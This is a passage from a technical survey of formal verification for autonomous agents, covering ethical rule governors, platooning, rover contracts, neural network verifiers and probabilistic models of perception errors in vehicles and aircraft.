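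Dennis and Fisher blame the fourth condition. To decide whether one thing is a means to another, the program computes what would happen without the first. Without the lights, nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. The lights are therefore the means of escape, and because they count as a bad result, the principle forbids using them. Raising the value of safety from 10 to a million would not help, because the condition depends only on whether a result is bad, not on how bad it is.

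The other options also fail, since none has a positive total. Turning on the lights alone totals −1. Attempting an evacuation in the dark moves nobody, so it totals 0, as does doing nothing. When Juno finds no permissible action, it does nothing by default, so the residents stay in the burning house.

The second and third conditions also fail in the model as printed, because it lists the lights, which have a value of −1, as an intended result and leaves out people's safety. Dennis and Fisher call this a simplified version, so the full program may have avoided those two failures. The authors are inclined to repair the model by treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then have a value of 0, and the −1 would belong to a side effect that helps nobody escape. This would satisfy the fourth condition and the authors' wording of the second, but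 not their formula for the second, which requires every intended result to have a value above 0. The third would still fail until someone lists people's safety as an intended result of the evacuation.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) suggests a slightly different test for a means, which makes the repair look less secure. Under this test, an effect is a mere side effect if the goal is still achievable after removing the things involved in that effect. Without the electricity there would be no light, so using electricity arguably remains a means of escape.

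The values in Dennis's talk cause a further problem because they include −1 for people leaving the house. People become safe by leaving, so the fourth condition would forbid evacuation even in daylight. The earlier Juno study has an exception that changes this value to 0 during a fire, which works only because someone anticipated that case.

### Correct programs and correct rules

The smart home applied its rules correctly, but the result was still unacceptable. Dennis and Fisher therefore separate two kinds of requirement. The first is used to check whether the program implements its ethical theory, usually by showing that it always picks the least bad option under that theory. The Asimov proofs are of this kind. The second is used to check whether the theory and its values are the right ones, by specifying what should happen in particular situations. For example, the home must evacuate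 in a fire, and the aircraft must not land on a road when an empty field is available.

A misprint in the original Ethan article shows why a designer needs to check an agent's choices in particular scenarios as well as prove that it follows its ranking. In one scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on towards an aircraft with people on board. In the text, hitting the other aircraft ranks worst and the agent turns left. The program listing numbers the four harms in reverse, so under the article's comparison rule, an agent using it would carry straight on. A proof that the agent follows its ranking would succeed with either version. To expose the error, someone would have to specify separately that the aircraft should turn left.

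A set of rules can also pass a consistency check because the system in the check does nothing. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) describes rules on consent, privacy and oversight for systems that use people's financial data. A solver, a program that searches for a situation satisfying every rule, confirmed that the rules were consistent. But in the situation it found, the system collected no data, used none and had no supervisor. The researchers therefore tested specific scenarios. The solver rejected every scenario that broke a rule, such as collecting data without valid consent, and allowed data collection when all the requirements were met. Showing that the rules allow legitimate collection matters as much as showing that they block violations, since rules that forbid everything would also reject every violation.

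Newer designs for ranking harms also need scenario tests. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, cite the work on the aircraft and propose using explicit ethical rankings throughout an AI system's development, as well as when it chooses actions. Their program also counts violations from the highest priority down. If an attacker asks where someone is, it chooses a lie, which breaks the rule on truthfulness, over an answer that endangers a life, without needing a special exception for lying to attackers. If two options tie, it reports that the rules don't settle the matter, so it would have flagged the tie between the road and the power lines.

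Drechsler and Plump also allow strict rules that override every ranked one. In their illustrative list, protection of life has the highest priority, 100, and non-discrimination is a strict rule. The program checks strict rules first, so it would reject a discriminatory rescue plan in favour of a non-discriminatory one that endangers lives. An institution could choose that order, but it should do so knowingly, since someone reading the list might conclude that life comes first. Drechsler and Plump also acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the facts supplied to the program. If another component wrongly reports that a message is not manipulative, the program can approve the message without breaking any rule.

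### Who approves the values

Many ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer, so a verifier cannot just require the agent to do the right thing. One response is to ask stakeholders, the people affected, what they value and in what order. Because the agent's rules are explicit, stakeholders can read and approve them. On this view, the system is then correct by construction and needs no further verification. The argument has some force, since nobody could read and approve values encoded in a neural network this way, and verification alone cannot decide whether damaging property is worse than harming an animal.

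Dennis and Fisher reply that people can approve a set of values without seeing what follows from them. The smart home's values looked harmless, with lights a small drawback and safety a large benefit. The researchers had not realised that the fourth condition would prevent an evacuation, and the team behind Juno could not agree on how to resolve the problem. It seems unrealistic to expect residents to notice what the designers missed.

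The reply is strongest when stakeholders approve only the inputs. They could also review the consequences, and anyone can object to the sentence "if there is a fire at night, the house will not evacuate". Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating verified requirements into ordinary language so that people untrained in logic can check them against their needs. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a related "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match an ethicist's. Both methods depend on someone thinking to ask about the right situation, and the test also depends on which ethicist gives the answers.

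Approval is harder to maintain if an agent's values change. Dennis and colleagues expect residents to revise their smart home's values, for instance when they change their minds about screen time. Trying out each revision is too risky where safety is involved, but a model checker could show a resident the situation in which a new setting breaks a safety rule. Dennis and Fisher extend this to systems that learn their users' values. Such a system would store what it learns as explicit rules, re-verify them against standard scenarios while in use, and flag preferences that conflict with standard ethics.

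They have not tested this idea. The times reported for the other agents suggest it could work for small sets of rules, since each check of the aircraft took under half a minute. But checking a single requirement for the Asimov governor with three tasks took about three days, and the robot could not safely use new values until such a check had finished.

Someone would also have to write the standard scenarios. A scenario with a fire in daylight would not have revealed the problem with the lights, so the researchers wanted the evacuation rule to hold regardless of the time of day and other background facts. And if a learned preference conflicts with a scenario, someone has to decide which should take priority. Dennis and colleagues list that decision among their open questions, along with who counts as a stakeholder and who gets left out.

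## Proofs that join the neural network and the symbolic agent

A decision-maker whose values everyone has approved is only one component of a machine that also has sensors, a route planner and motors. No single tool can verify all of these, so researchers check each component with a method that suits it, usually against a simplified model of the rest. They then need an argument that the separate results together imply a result about the whole machine. They have made such arguments, with some gaps, for hand-programmed components. A neural network is harder to include because it is often unclear how to state what it should do.

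### Decisions and timing in a platoon

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, combined two model checkers. In a platoon, a person drives the lead vehicle and the others follow it automatically, about 5 metres apart. A vehicle that wants to join in front of a member, X, goes through these steps:

1. It asks the leader for a place in front of X.
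2. If the platoon has room, the leader tells X to drop back.
3. Once X has opened a gap of about 17 metres, the leader sends its agreement.
4. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand. The vehicle's agent then turns on automatic speed control and, less than 20 metres from the vehicle in front, automatic steering.
5. The vehicle reports that it has joined, and the leader tells X to close the gap.

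Each vehicle has a Gwendolen agent for these decisions. The agent must not start a lane change without the leader's agreement, and the whole manoeuvre must finish in time. Kamali and colleagues checked the first requirement with AJPF. Because AJPF has no clocks and is too slow to check several vehicles together, they gave the timing to UPPAAL:

| | Agents | Vehicle controls and messages |
|---|---|---|
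| AJPF | the real program, one agent at a time | simplified: percepts and messages may arrive at any moment |
| UPPAAL | simplified, all agents together | modelled with clocks |
| The system they want to verify | the real programs, all together | modelled with clocks |

Dennis reports a theorem that if AJPF proves a requirement on the agent and UPPAAL proves one on the timing, both hold for the system in the last row. Such theorems rely on the idea that a simplified model should allow everything the real component can do, and possibly more. If no run of the model breaks a requirement, no run of the real system can either.

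The method also works only if each requirement can be split into one part for each tool. "The manoeuvre finishes within five seconds, and the agent believes that it has started" can be split this way, but "Within five seconds the agent believes that it has started" cannot, because it puts a time limit on a belief. Kamali and colleagues needed only requirements that could be split.

AJPF proved that if a vehicle with the goal of joining a platoon never believes it has received the leader's agreement, it never starts to join. UPPAAL proved that if a vehicle receives an agreement, the platoon has already opened a space for it. Dennis concludes that a vehicle never starts to join until there is a space.

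That conclusion also assumes that a vehicle believes an agreement has arrived only when one has, because the first result is about the belief and the second is about the actual arrival. If a forged message could create the belief, a vehicle might move over with no gap beside it, and both results would still be true. In Dennis's wording, the first result would also allow a vehicle to change lane first and get the agreement later. The program doesn't do this, because its lane-changing plan requires the agreement, but the combined sentence does not rule it out.

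The simplified agents in UPPAAL also lack the code for unexpected events. The model therefore doesn't allow everything the real program can do, and the timing result seems to cover only runs without such events. Kamali and colleagues left steering and speed control to standard control engineering methods, and tested the vehicle side in a driving simulator and on small outdoor rovers.

### Contracts between a rover's components

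A theorem made for two tools is hard to reuse on a machine with six components. Contracts are more flexible. A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs, and engineers may use any method to show that the component keeps it. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, give a rule for connecting two components in a line. It has three premises:

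- If component 1's assumption holds, its guarantee eventually holds.
- Component 1's guarantee implies component 2's assumption.
- If component 2's assumption holds, its guarantee eventually holds.

It follows that if component 1's assumption holds, component 2's guarantee eventually holds. Further components can join the line in the same way.

Dennis applies contracts to a search-and-rescue rover with a camera, a heat sensor, a battery monitor and a route planner. It has two BDI agents. The goal agent chooses where to go, and the plan agent chooses a route and watches the battery. The designers want to know that the rover will head for its charger when it needs to. The argument goes roughly as follows:

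1. The planner sends its routes to the plan agent, and all of them are longer than the remaining battery power allows.
2. By its contract, the plan agent sends the goal agent a message that the rover must recharge.
3. By its contract, the goal agent makes the charger the target whenever a recharge is needed.
4. The planner looks for routes to the new target. Dennis and colleagues modelled its algorithm in Event-B, a formal specification language, and proved that every route it suggests includes the target.
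5. The plan agent therefore adopts a route that includes the charger, unless the planner finds no route at all.

Two general rules connect these steps. The first is that when a component sends output, every component connected to it receives input. The second is that if a component's assumption holds, its guarantee eventually holds too, and facts about variables it does not update still hold when it finishes. The second rule lets the proof assume that the need to recharge persists while the goal agent is working. This rule can be only approximately true for the battery level, since the rover uses power while it computes.

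The third step is the weakest. The goal agent's contract requires that, for any set of positions, the target is the one with the strongest heat signal unless the rover needs to recharge. AJPF checked this only for particular positions that the researchers had written into the verification environment. Requirements in AJPF cannot express "for every position", so a separate argument would be needed to show that the program treats all positions alike. That is probably true of a program that only compares heat readings, but the derivation uses the general contract as if AJPF had proved it.

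The printed version of the final result also appears to contain a mistake. According to the prose, eventually either the current plan has the charger as its goal or there is no route to the charger. The formula gives the second alternative as PlanSet ≠ ∅, which means that the planner has found at least one route. To match the prose, it should be PlanSet = ∅. As printed, a rover that has a route to any one place satisfies the formula, even if it never tries to recharge.

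Even the corrected result covers only the rover's plan to go to the charger and doesn't guarantee that the rover will get there. All the earlier routes were too long for the battery, and the route to the charger may also be too long. A stronger contract would require the rover to turn back while it still had enough power to reach the charger.

Contracts also make it easy to combine strong and weak evidence. Cardoso and colleagues use the example of an inspection rover with three components in a line. A detection component finds obstacles, a planner produces routes that avoid them, and a Gwendolen agent picks the shortest. The team formally verified the contracts of the planner and the agent. Applying the rule twice then shows that if the detection component receives valid input, the agent eventually returns the shortest obstacle-free path.

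The conclusion relies on the detection component's guarantee to report every obstacle. Cardoso and colleagues leave that guarantee to testing because the component may include machine learning, which in their view "cannot be formally verified". The final formula doesn't distinguish the tested guarantee from the proved ones. They suggest recording the kinds of evidence for each component and having more confidence in those supported by both tests and proofs. This is sensible because proofs usually cover a simplified model, while tests run the real code. But it doesn't measure how often the detection component misses an obstacle.

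*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) extends the method to robots built on ROS, a widely used set of software for connecting robot components. In its main case study, the researchers wrote contracts for the components of an existing robot. They model-checked the agent's program, verified the radiation sensor's software with Hoare logic, a method for proving what will be true after a piece of code runs, and used a tool called ROSMonitoring for checks while the robot was running. Each contract takes in one item of data and produces at most one output, which makes it awkward to describe a component that needs several camera frames to confirm an obstacle.

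### What network verifiers prove

Neural network verifiers can prove that whenever a network's inputs satisfy one condition, its outputs satisfy another. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the usual method, which is to search for a counterexample, an input that meets the first condition but whose output breaks the second. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property for infinitely many possible inputs, which testing cannot do.

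The most familiar property is local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. For a network f and a chosen input x̂, it says that for every x,

if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

Here ‖x̂ − x‖ measures how far apart the two inputs are, and ε and δ are small numbers that the engineer picks. For a network that labels images, engineers usually require the label to stay the same. For example, if each pixel in a photograph of a pedestrian has a brightness between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.01, the verifier has to show that the label remains "pedestrian" for every alteration that changes no pixel by more than 0.01. Such proofs matter because accurate networks often lack this property. Researchers have found changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give a different answer.

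A robust network can still be wrong. For example, a network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust, because changing the pixels never changes its answer. A proof about one photograph also covers only images almost identical to it. If the pedestrian in the photograph takes another step, or it starts to rain, many pixels change by far more than 0.01.

Proving that a network detects pedestrians would require a formula for which images show pedestrians, and nobody has one. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that even the set of inputs a network will receive in operation usually has no precise definition. Researchers therefore commonly verify the network only in a small region around each training image, which leaves out most of the images that a car's camera will record.

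Verifiers can prove more useful properties when a network's inputs are physical measurements. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, comes from a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and its output is one of five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict". One requirement is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. An aviation engineer can judge whether this requirement is right because every term in it has a meaning outside the network, but couldn't do the same for a requirement about a single pixel in an image.

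Size is another limit, though a less severe one than it used to be. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialised verifiers can handle networks of up to millions of neurons, while general-purpose proof assistants, in which a person guides the proof, have managed only a few hundred neurons on their own. Verifiers have reached the larger figure only for some properties, so they can't necessarily prove any property of any network that size. Modern networks also often have millions or billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

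The network that runs also differs from the one in the proof. Verifiers typically treat a network's numbers as exact, but a real computer rounds them, in some cases to as few as 4 bits. Daggitt and colleagues report that this mismatch has affected the soundness of verifiers, and they call it an open problem.

### From metres to network inputs

An engineer may specify what a network should do in terms of distances and speeds, but the verifier needs a statement about the network's own inputs and outputs, which are usually rescaled numbers without units. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to connect the two kinds of statement the embedding gap. Engineers usually write the requirement three times, once for training the network, once for the verifier and once for the proof about the surrounding program. Someone then judges informally that all three versions mean the same thing.

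Their tool, Vehicle, takes a single version written in real-world terms and translates it into the other forms. They demonstrate it on a car driving along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line, and a small neural network uses the latest two readings to decide how much to change the car's sideways speed. The car must never leave the road as long as the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

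The proof connects three properties:

| Property | What it says | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | the car never leaves the road | Agda, a proof assistant, for any controller with the property below |
| Controller, in metres | if both readings are within 3.25 of the centre, then output + 2 × current reading − previous reading is between −1.25 and 1.25 | Vehicle, for any network with the property below |
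| Network, in rescaled numbers | the same condition on inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625 | Marabou, a neural network verifier |

The condition in the middle row looks arbitrary, but a little algebra explains it. Each time step, the car's sideways speed and the wind move it, and then the controller adjusts the speed. Substituting the controller's output into these equations makes the car's current position and speed cancel out, which leaves

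next position = change in wind − 2 × current sensor error + previous sensor error + d,

where d is the quantity that the controller must keep between −1.25 and 1.25. At worst, the wind contributes 1, the current error 0.5, the previous error 0.25 and d just under 1.25. These add up to just under 3, and the edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre. So if the car is on the road now, it will still be there after the next step, and by repeating the argument one can cover a drive of any length.

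The last row is a change of scale. The network receives (reading + 4) ÷ 8 instead of the reading, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625 and −3.25 becomes 0.09375. If x₀ and x₁ are the rescaled current and previous readings and y is the output, the condition on d becomes

2.75 < y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25.

Marabou searches for inputs in the permitted range that violate either bound. If it finds none, the network has the required property, and the three results together prove that the car stays on the road. If it finds one, Vehicle converts it back into metres so that the engineer can read it as a pair of sensor readings.

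Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first modular proof of a complete neuro-symbolic program to use both a network verifier and a proof assistant. They call the example a toy. It hardly needs a neural network, since a controller that outputs the previous reading minus twice the current one would make d exactly 0. A real car would also have to avoid obstacles and reach a destination.

The combined proof relies on some steps that nobody has proved. Agda uses Vehicle's result that the network passed without checking it, although Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file so that the proof fails if someone retrains the network. Daggitt and colleagues proved that Vehicle translates requirements correctly for training and for the verifier, but they have not proved this for the translation into Agda. Vehicle can also prove only what Marabou can check, and Marabou accepts only linear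 conditions. This rules out, for example, a limit on the product of two of the network's outputs.

The sensor is a larger concern for an autonomous car. The bounds in the example leave no margin, so if the sensor error were 0.3 metres instead of 0.25, the worst case would be 3.15 metres and the car could leave the road. If another neural network estimated the car's position from a camera, the proof would need that network to be accurate to within 0.25 metres on every image the camera could record, and again there is no formula for those images. Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle is hard to apply to computer vision for this reason. They regard it as complementary to methods that give statistical guarantees about networks used as sensors.

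A BDI agent could in principle replace the symbolic program. The real-world property would then be about percepts, for instance that `obstacle` is present whenever something is within ten metres. Combined with a proof that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes `obstacle`, this would give a result about actual obstacles as well as the agent's beliefs. The perception property would be the difficult one to prove, because AJPF already checks requirements like the one on the agent.

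### Models that contain the network

Researchers can put the network inside the model they analyse, instead of proving separate results and connecting them. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) does this with a mathematical game in which agents choose their actions at the same time and chance affects what happens next. Each agent has a finite number of internal states and percepts, but the world around it is continuous, so a vehicle can be at any point in a car park.

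A perception function connects the two. For agent i in a game with two agents, it has the form

obsᵢ : Loc₁ × Loc₂ × S_E → Perᵢ.

A neural network takes the internal states of both agents (Loc₁ and Loc₂) and the state of the environment (S_E), and returns one of agent i's percepts (Perᵢ). At each step the agents act, their internal states and the environment change, and the network then produces new percepts from the new states.

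In this model, each percept depends on the actual state of the world, whereas AJPF's verification environment can supply any percept at any time. If the network classifies an obstacle as a clear path, the model includes that error in exactly the situations where the network makes it. The analysis is possible because the network divides the continuous world into regions that each produce a single percept. For a common type of network, these regions have flat boundaries, so a program can calculate with them.

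Yan and colleagues give the example of a square car park, 4 units on each side, which perception divides into 16 cells. They describe a small neural network that does this with one hidden layer of 10 neurons. Its cells have irregular borders, so a vehicle near a border can perceive itself to be in the wrong cell. But when they computed strategies for the vehicles, they used a simpler perception function with straight borders. The computation took 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds. Points in the game also depend on percepts, so the two vehicles count as having crashed when perception puts them in the same cell, whether or not they touch.

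*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) analyses two approaching aircraft, each with a collision-avoidance system called VerticalCAS that uses real neural networks. Every second, the system takes in the difference in altitude, both climb rates and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely apart horizontally. It then gives one of nine pieces of advice, which is the agent's percept. The system has nine networks, one for each possible previous piece of advice, and each network has seven hidden layers of 45 neurons. The pilots decide whether to follow the advice based partly on how much they trust it, on a scale from 1 to 4.

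The researchers looked for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither pilot could do better by changing strategy alone. Starting from one fixed situation, their program ran the networks in every state that could follow, up to the moment when the aircraft lose horizontal separation:

| Seconds until that moment | States if trust changes predictably | States if trust changes partly by chance | Time to build the larger model | Vertical distance reached |
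|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 251 | 0.1 s | 82 ft |
| 3 | 836 | 3,174 | 4.4 s | 123 ft |
| 4 | 6,997 | 36,639 | 1,497 s | 199 ft |

A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Two seconds were therefore too few to reach a safe height difference, but three were enough. Each extra second multiplied the number of states by roughly 8 to 13, and building the four-second model took 25 minutes.

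These results are less reassuring than a safety proof. They cover one starting situation and a few seconds of flight. The strategies optimise the total of safety, trust and fuel use, and in the four-second cases the pilots ignored the advice 20 to 25 per cent of the time. An equilibrium also assumes that the other pilot follows the equilibrium strategy. Yan and colleagues found that equilibrium strategies reached safety sooner than strategies that treat the other aircraft as an opponent, but a safety engineer may still prefer to treat it as one, since its pilot could do something unexpected.

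Both papers also assume full observability, so an agent's strategy can depend on the complete state of the world and not only on its percepts. In the car park, a strategy may use a vehicle's exact coordinates even though the vehicle perceives only a cell. This weakens the method where it seemed most promising, because a strategy can use the true position when an agent with a false percept would have to act on that percept. Yan and colleagues leave games with partial information to future work and expect them to be considerably harder to solve.

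### How far ahead a check can look

Yan and colleagues took the aircraft scenario from earlier work by Akintunde and colleagues, who had verified agents with neural perception but no randomness. Akintunde and colleagues showed that whether such agents can ever reach a given situation, with no limit on time, is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every such system. A BDI agent with finitely many states avoids this problem, but in a continuous world the aircraft can keep reaching new altitudes and speeds.

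Setting a limit on the number of steps makes the question answerable. Akintunde and colleagues turn it into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. This works because of how the networks calculate. A common type of neuron adds up its inputs to get a number z and outputs y = max(0, z), which is linear on either side of zero. The usual encoding gives each neuron an extra unknown b, which must be 0 or 1, and a constant M larger than z can ever be in either direction:

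- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ M × b
- y ≤ z + M × (1 − b)

If b is 1, these constraints force y to equal z, and if b is 0, they force y to be 0. Once every neuron, action and movement is encoded this way for each step, a solver can search for values that satisfy all the constraints and end in a collision. Any values it finds describe a run in which the agents collide. If it proves that none exist, no collision can happen within the encoded steps.

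The number of yes-or-no unknowns grows quickly. One of the VerticalCAS networks has 315 hidden neurons, so it needs 315 unknowns each time it gives advice, and each additional second of flight adds more for both aircraft. Yan and colleagues avoid this by running the network on each state they reach, which also lets them use other types of network. But they have to start from a fixed situation, whereas a solver can in principle treat the starting altitude as another unknown and cover a whole range at once.

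A check of ten steps doesn't show what happens at the eleventh, but people can find proofs for particular systems that cover any number of steps. The proof for the car in the crosswind covers drives of any length because someone found a condition that keeps the car on the road for one more step, and the network was small enough for Marabou to check that condition.

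## Measured errors of neural perception

The proof for the car in the crosswind relied on a limit to the sensor's error, and nobody can yet prove such a limit for a network that interprets camera images. Engineers can instead run the network on images with known answers, count its mistakes, and use the counts to estimate how often the whole machine will fail.

The counts go into a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each answer in each true situation. This invented one describes an obstacle detector:

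| True situation | Detector reports `obstacle` | Detector reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| obstacle | 980 | 20 |
| clear path | 10 | 990 |

Dividing each row by its total turns the counts into probabilities. The detector misses 2 per cent of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of images of a clear path. These figures form a probabilistic abstraction, a small model that replaces the camera and the network. It stays small however large the network is, because it records only what the network outputs and how often.

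Joining the abstraction to a model of the controller and the machine's movements gives a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the current state. A model checker such as PRISM can then compute the chance of ever reaching a failure state. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) builds such chains from confusion matrices. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces a camera and its network with a similar abstraction, and also explores how to account for uncertainty in the measured probabilities.

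### One proof, three accident rates

To continue the invented example, suppose that a robot is driving towards a fallen drum and its camera takes three frames before it is too late to brake. Someone has proved that the robot's agent stops whenever it believes there is an obstacle, so the robot hits the drum only if the detector misses it three times running. The answer depends on how the misses are related:

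| If the detector misses one frame | Calculation | Chance of missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| the next is no more likely to be a miss | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.000008, or 1 in 125,000 |
| the next is a miss half the time | 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.005, or 1 in 200 |
| it misses the others too | 0.02 × 1 × 1 | 0.02, or 1 in 50 |

The case in the last row is 2,500 times as dangerous as the case in the first. The proof about the agent is the same in all three rows. The confusion matrix is also the same, because it counts frames individually, regardless of their order.

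Both extremes can occur in practice. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, gives an example of each for a system that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. If rain causes the errors, one can treat each as independent of the last. If the car's reflective surface causes them, they will persist from frame to frame. A Markov chain can represent persistent errors by adding a state such as "lens dusty", with its own miss rate, but developers have to anticipate the dust and collect images taken through it.

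### A dark taxiway

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such a condition can matter. The study examines TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The study divides the distances into five bands and the headings into three, which gives 15 states. A sixteenth state represents failure, meaning the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off course.

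Separate confusion matrices for the bright and dark test images show that TaxiNet got the heading right in 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. The errors in dark images were also skewed towards one side. When the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight ahead, the network got both position and heading right in 499 dark images, but in 621 it classified the aircraft as turned in one particular direction.

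The chance of moving from state s to state s′ in one step is the total probability of all the network outputs that would make the controller steer the aircraft from s to s′. Watson and colleagues calculated the chance of failure over two stretches of 20 steps each, for an aircraft with at least a 90 per cent chance of starting on the line and pointing straight:

| Lighting | Worst-case chance of failure |
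|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| all images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure comes from a single confusion matrix for all the images, which amounts to assuming that the light changes at random at every step. Errors cluster in the dark, but pooling spreads them out, so the figure is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and much too low for a dark one.

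The order of light and dark stretches may not be known in advance, so Watson and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any order. Suppose that an aircraft starting within some range of conditions fails on each kind of stretch with a probability of at most ε, and that if it gets through, it is within that range again. Then the probability of failure over k stretches, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. They found that an ε of 0.306 works for mixtures of light and dark. The bound is then 52 per cent for two stretches and 84 per cent for five, which would rule out using the system at night.

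Their other case was a model racing car with simulated lidar, which measures distance with laser light. With a similarly good start, the worst-case chance of failure was 6.9 per cent over four right turns and 33.8 per cent over four left turns, so a designer might allow the car only on clockwise tracks. They assumed that the car always had correct information about which kind of track it was on.

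Watson and colleagues list the changed conditions they consider and use separate data for each, so their analysis does not cover fog without images of a foggy taxiway. Within each condition, they assume that errors depend only on the current state. A smear on the lens that lasts for ten frames would violate this assumption. They did not compare the predicted failure rates with new runs of either machine, and they advise taking the high figures "with a grain of salt" because the models are simplified.

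### Allowing for too little data

A measured error rate can also be wrong because the sample was small. If a detector finds the obstacle in 90 images out of 100, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 82 to 95 per cent. With 9,000 out of 10,000, the interval narrows to between 89.4 and 90.6 per cent. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces single figures in the model with such intervals.

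Their example is a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, but only in moments when the image recogniser YOLO11 detects it. The requirement is that the car never comes within 5 metres of the obstacle. They built the perception model as follows:

1. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approached a red Toyota Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second. This produced 181,000 records of the distance and whether YOLO11 detected the Prius.
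2. They divided the distances into bands and calculated a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. To be 95 per cent sure that all the intervals are right, each one has to be stricter. With 20 bands, for example, each needs a confidence of 99.75 per cent.
3. They widened each interval again, because the detection rate changes between the near and far ends of a band. To estimate by how much, they fitted a smooth curve to all the data.

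PRISM then computed the highest and lowest collision probabilities consistent with the intervals. The width of the bands is a compromise, because narrow bands contain less data and wide ones need more widening in the third step.

To test the result, they ran the braking system 500 more times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash rate between 62 and 70 per cent. Their calculated range contained this whole interval at every band width they tried. An earlier method that used the measured rates without confidence intervals missed the true rate every time. A correct range does not mean the car is safe, since it crashed in about two-thirds of these runs.

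The method's proof assumes that the true detection rate varies within a band by no more than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues say this largely held in their experiments and leave the theory for later work. A more serious worry is that the confidence intervals treat every record as independent. Each approach supplied about 360 records, and consecutive frames of the same parked car look much alike, so the data contain less information than their number suggests. The bound held in test runs with a new speed and starting distance, but they describe no change of weather, light or obstacle.

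### Checking whether the old figures still apply

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address new conditions. They build a model with intervals for the error rates, much as Cleaveland and colleagues do, and compute a minimum chance of success. Before using the system somewhere else, they collect data there and estimate how likely it is that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. The guarantee combines the two probabilities, for instance that with 70 per cent confidence the system succeeds at least 58 per cent of the time.

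To get the confidence figure, they divide the possible positions into tiles. For each tile, they count the network's estimates in the new data and use Bayes' theorem to work out which error rates are plausible. They then calculate what share of those rates falls inside the intervals.

The method was tested on a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting a wall, using noisy estimates of where the target is. The model checker PRISM calculated that the agent's chance of success was between 58 and 100 per cent. In four sets of 1,000 runs under unchanged conditions, the agent always succeeded, and the method gave a confidence of 65 to 78 per cent that the model still applied. In ten further sets, with a constant error added to the estimates, the success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent, below the guaranteed minimum. The confidence dropped to zero in every one of these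 sets, so the method detected that the guarantee no longer applied.

This was an easy test, because the researchers left out the smaller shifts, which they could not clearly classify as inside or outside the model. An operator would most need help with those shifts, since a camera that has slipped slightly on its mount is harder to notice than one pointing at the ground.

The theorem covers the most cautious method, which takes the confidence of the worst tile, but the experiments report the median tile because tiles with little data gave figures too low to be useful. Perception could therefore be very poor in almost half the tiles, including all those next to the wall, without affecting the reported result.

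The second experiment used real image processing in a standard task where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The guaranteed chance of success was 99.91 per cent, but this was for starting points where the car was already well up the slope and at or near top speed. Peper and colleagues checked the model against new images only at the original noise level. The guarantees can also depend heavily on the width of the tiles. For the target-seeking agent, the minimum chance of success was 6.7 per cent with tiles 0.8 units wide and 69.5 per cent with tiles 0.75 units wide. Both bounds may be true, but 6.7 per cent is too low to be of much use.

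| Study | How it treats changed conditions | Did the bound hold on new data? |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | separate error rates for each listed condition | not tested |
| Cleaveland and colleagues | not covered | yes, in the same simulated setting |
| Peper and colleagues | new data show whether the old model still fits | yes in unchanged conditions; no after large shifts, which the method detected |

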